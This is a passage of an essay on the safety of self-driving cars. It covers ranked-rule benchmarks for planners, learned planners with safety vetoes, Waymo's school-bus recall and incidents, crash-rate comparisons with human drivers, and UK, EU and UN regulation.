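| Precautionary | Reduce dangers that could arise later |
| Social interpretability | Make the car predictable to others |
| Progress | Reach the destination |
| Comfort | Drive smoothly |

Nineteen rules allow more than 10³⁵ priority orders, so users rank groups of rules instead. For an ambulance on duty, for example, they could move progress above road compliance.

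To score a drive, the benchmark gives each rule a weight of 2^m, where *m* is the number of rules ranked below it. It then adds up the weights of the broken rules and divides by the total weight of all the rules. If "no collisions" ranks first, another rule ranks second, and two more tie for last, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A collision therefore counts for more than breaking the other three rules together.

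Averaging over many drives can reverse this order. Before the division, a planner that causes a collision in 1 drive out of 100 averages 0.08, while one that breaks a bottom rule in 10 averages 0.10, so the planner that caused a collision gets the better score. Anyone comparing planners should therefore look at the top group separately.

The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. For common scenes with two other vehicles and a pedestrian, Chang and colleagues chose 100 of 3,232 possible combinations so that every other combination differs from a chosen one in at most two features. Their generator for common scenes includes cars and pedestrians but no cyclists, so these scenes can't test how a car overtakes a bicycle.

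A search program tested two planners, one that followed a trajectory supplied in advance and one that had learned from rewards in a simulator. It made 30 attempts per scenario, varying details such as speeds and braking force and looking for drives in which the planner broke a rule.

| Scenarios | Drives with a broken rule: path follower | Drives with a broken rule: learned | Average error: path follower | Average error: learned |
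|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The learned planner did worse than the path follower in common scenes and much better in near-accidents. This is weak evidence about whether rules or learning work better, because the path follower, which Chang and colleagues call rule-based, doesn't rank rules or weigh one against another. The failure rates also look worse than they are, because the search was designed to find failures and a drive counts as a failure even if it breaks only a comfort rule.

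Chang and colleagues also compared their ranking with people's choices between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenes. The ranking agreed with the group's preference in 81% of pairs, almost as often as a typical individual does (about 84%). Changing the order of the groups to suit each scene raised agreement to 86%.

When several pedestrians came close to the car, the ranking placed changing lanes higher because it gave them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the close pass. This suggests that people consider who is responsible for a danger as well as how large it is. The ranking also depends on how a rule is worded. When Chang and colleagues required only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road, the ranking changed for 69 pairs.

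Outside testers can also identify an unsafe driving system before it is deployed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. A failure this large is convincing evidence against putting a car on the road, but passing would be weaker evidence that it is safe, since a developer can tune a planner to a known set of scenes.

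### A learned planner with a veto

Many companies combine learning with rules. Typically, a learned planner generates a trajectory, and separate software checks it against hard constraints, such as a safe following distance. The car follows the trajectory if it passes; otherwise, the software checks the next candidate or substitutes a fallback, such as braking in the lane.

Waymo's onboard checks follow this pattern, and Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can supply the constraints. Nvidia's software for Mercedes-Benz pairs a learned driving model with a conventional safety system.

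The attraction is that engineers can verify the small rule layer without understanding the large network. They can prove that every trajectory *u* the car drives satisfies

g(u, ŝ) ≤ 0

where *g* measures how far the trajectory breaks a rule and *ŝ* is the scene as the car perceives it. But people on the street need g(u, s) ≤ 0, where *s* is the real scene. If the planner and the veto share one perception system, a pedestrian missing from *ŝ* is missing for both.

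The effect can be large, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the learned planner proposes a dangerous trajectory in 1 of every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian, and that a fifth of these proposals arise because the detector missed the person. With correct data, the veto overlooks 1 dangerous trajectory in 1,000. If *k* is the chance that the veto's own perception also misses a person the planner's detector missed, the rate of dangerous trajectories that get through is

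0.0001 × (0.2 × k + 0.8 × 0.001)

| Perception behind the veto | Dangerous trajectories that get through |
|---|---|
| Almost never repeats the planner's misses (k = 0.001) | 1 in 10 million encounters |
| Separate, but repeats 5% of the misses | about 1 in 930,000 |
| Shared with the planner (k = 1) | about 1 in 50,000 |

If a company multiplied the two error rates as if they were independent, it would overstate its system's safety by a factor of 200.

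Separate sensors help, but they also add false alarms. In a design published by Mobileye, a main system plans, a guardian checks the plan, and a fallback system makes its own plan, which the car follows only if the guardian rejects the main system's plan. A false alarm therefore leads to a different sensible plan instead of an emergency stop. The design still fails if two of the three parts go wrong together, which is more likely at dusk or in heavy rain.

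The fallback can also be the dangerous choice, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath. Some failures begin after perception has worked. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes Waymo cars on faster roads that might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. A simple veto could prevent that, because the car has already detected the flooding.

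### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. Few traffic rules are closer to absolute, so this one is a good test of a driving system whose behavior is mostly learned from data.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began breaking the rule on stopping for school buses in a new way. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software is designed to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An update dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what others intend to do. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

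Media reports led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October into Waymo cars driving around stopped school buses (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo updated its 3,067 affected cars in November and filed a recall in December. It counted 12 citations for passing stopped buses and no collisions.

This was a mistake in the priorities, and ranked rules are good at preventing such mistakes. If staying stopped for a bus strictly outranks keeping out of a priority vehicle's way, a wrong prediction about blocking the bus can't make the car move. A model checker could have confirmed this for every combination of predictions. Waymo in effect corrected the ranking, so the car no longer puts getting out of the way above staying stopped.

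On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A perfect ranking would not have helped, because the car acted on false information from a person. Designing the software to require much stronger evidence for moving than for staying put could have helped, and since the car had already stopped, waiting would have done little harm.

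Fisher and colleagues argue that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did, because a car might speed from a wrong belief about the limit or to avoid a crash. Similarly, the two bus failures look alike from a camera on the bus, but fixing one requires changing the priorities, and fixing the other requires changing how the car treats advice.

There may be further causes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards, and that the Austin district had documented 23 by late January, some of them after the update. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another on 25 March. Any violation before August must have had a different cause from the one in the recall.

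In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents came after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, so Waymo's cars may well obey the rule more often than people do, which matters for the number of children hurt. But Waymo knew that its cars were breaking the rule and could act on it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman asks when a company should suspend service if it knows its software breaks a traffic law. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it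 had stopped or planned to.

Waymo did restrict freeway driving while it worked on a remedy for a later fault that could send cars into closed freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA. A similar pause for an hour or two on school days would have been a modest restriction.

The remedy's effect is fairly easy to measure. Waymo's safety chief says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the figure is 3,000, ten weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. The violation count should come from cameras on the buses, because the police don't cite every violation.

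### The crash record

The crash figures are much more favourable to Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), the newest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers in the same places (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76 to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also statistically significantly less frequent, and no crash type was significantly more frequent.

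Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. These are crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault:

| Crash type | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
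| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All types | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |

Crashes with serious injuries or deaths fell by 95%, from about 58 expected to about 3.

The company produced these figures itself, but an outside study also found a large benefit. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that this result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, allowing for chance alone, and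 the judgements about each report add more uncertainty.

Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers, and were themselves hit from behind 40% less often. This is some evidence against the concern that cautious cars cause rear-end crashes by braking too often.

Crash counts show something about how risk is distributed. If Waymo's cars crashed at human rates, pedestrian and cyclist crashes would make up about 15% of their injury crashes. The actual share is about 9%, so these groups have benefited more than average. The counts don't show why. The cars may give cyclists more room even when that is worse for their passengers, or the difference may come from removing drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone.

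A figure for all pedestrians can also hide a worse result for a smaller group. Suppose that 9 of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes would have injured children and that 3 of Waymo's 7 did. The reduction would be 67% for children and 95% for adults, but the published figure would still be 93%. With so few crashes, nobody could tell whether such a gap was due to chance, so even a very good record can't rule out the unequal detection found in tests of pedestrian detectors.

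Researchers also can't make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because no national rule requires companies to report their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. This shows which crashes are unusually common for driverless cars, but not whether riding in one or walking near one is safer. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that crash counts leave out cars that block emergency vehicles or illegally pass school buses when no crash results.

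How well a driverless car compares with a human driver can depend on which part of the drive is compared. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. The company said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If the model is right, the car reacted much better than an attentive human would have. But the model covers only what happened once the child was emerging, so it leaves open whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past a double-parked car outside a school, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is investigating how the cars should behave in such places.

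### What the law requires

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for safer roads overall and for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That driver standard is stricter than the human average in Waymo's statistics, which includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. An 82% reduction is strong evidence of safety, but it doesn't by itself show that a car meets the British standard. The Act doesn't specify how risk should be shared, although ministers could add such a requirement to the principles.

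The EU comes closest to such a requirement. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, says that protecting people outside the vehicle must not take lower priority than protecting those inside. It also forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. A planner that moved towards every cyclist to shield its passenger would arguably break the first provision. But the regulation gives no measure of how risk is shared, so an inspector would have trouble proving a breach from a few test drives.

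The same regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 20 mph, that is one death per 200 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target, more than twice the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. No company can gather that evidence before launch, so regulators also rely on audits and tests.

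UN experts have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case, tests, and reporting once the cars are in use. It is meant to prevent unreasonable risk to passengers and other road users, but it gives no formula for dividing risk between them. The United States relies more on crash reports, investigations and recalls after deployment.

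Drone rules address risk to bystanders more directly. Because the SORA target counts only deaths on the ground, an operator can't use benefits to its customers to offset danger to the people below. The operator can still send every flight over the same houses, however.

### Evidence that would settle more

Crashes are too rare to show how a planner treats particular people, but close passes are common. If regulators required companies to log the gap each time a car overtook a cyclist, 10,000 passes would be enough to measure a 1% rate of passing too close to within about 0.2 percentage points. A sample of the logs should be checked against street cameras or sensors on bicycles, because the measurement error that caused a close pass could also make the logged gap wrong. Logging the space given to oncoming vehicles would show whether the car protected cyclists by putting other people at greater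 risk.

Regulators could also find out whether tests predict behaviour on the road. Waymo could run the software from before and after the August 2025 update through the same simulated bus stops. If the new version failed and the old one passed, better testing would have caught the fault, and supporters of learning could fairly argue that a proof was unnecessary. If both versions passed, the simulation must leave out something about real buses. That would greatly strengthen the case for proving the priority separately and for keeping cameras on the buses.

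Public trust may not follow any of this evidence closely. Teoh and colleagues note that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to damage public confidence and end both programmes. Researchers could show different groups of people a car's ranked rules, its test results or its crash record, and ask whether they would let it drive past their child's school. They could then tell every group about one serious failure and ask again. If people who had read the rules kept more of their trust because they could see what had gone wrong, that would be a practical argument for readable rules, even if cars with learned driving behaviour had a better crash record.
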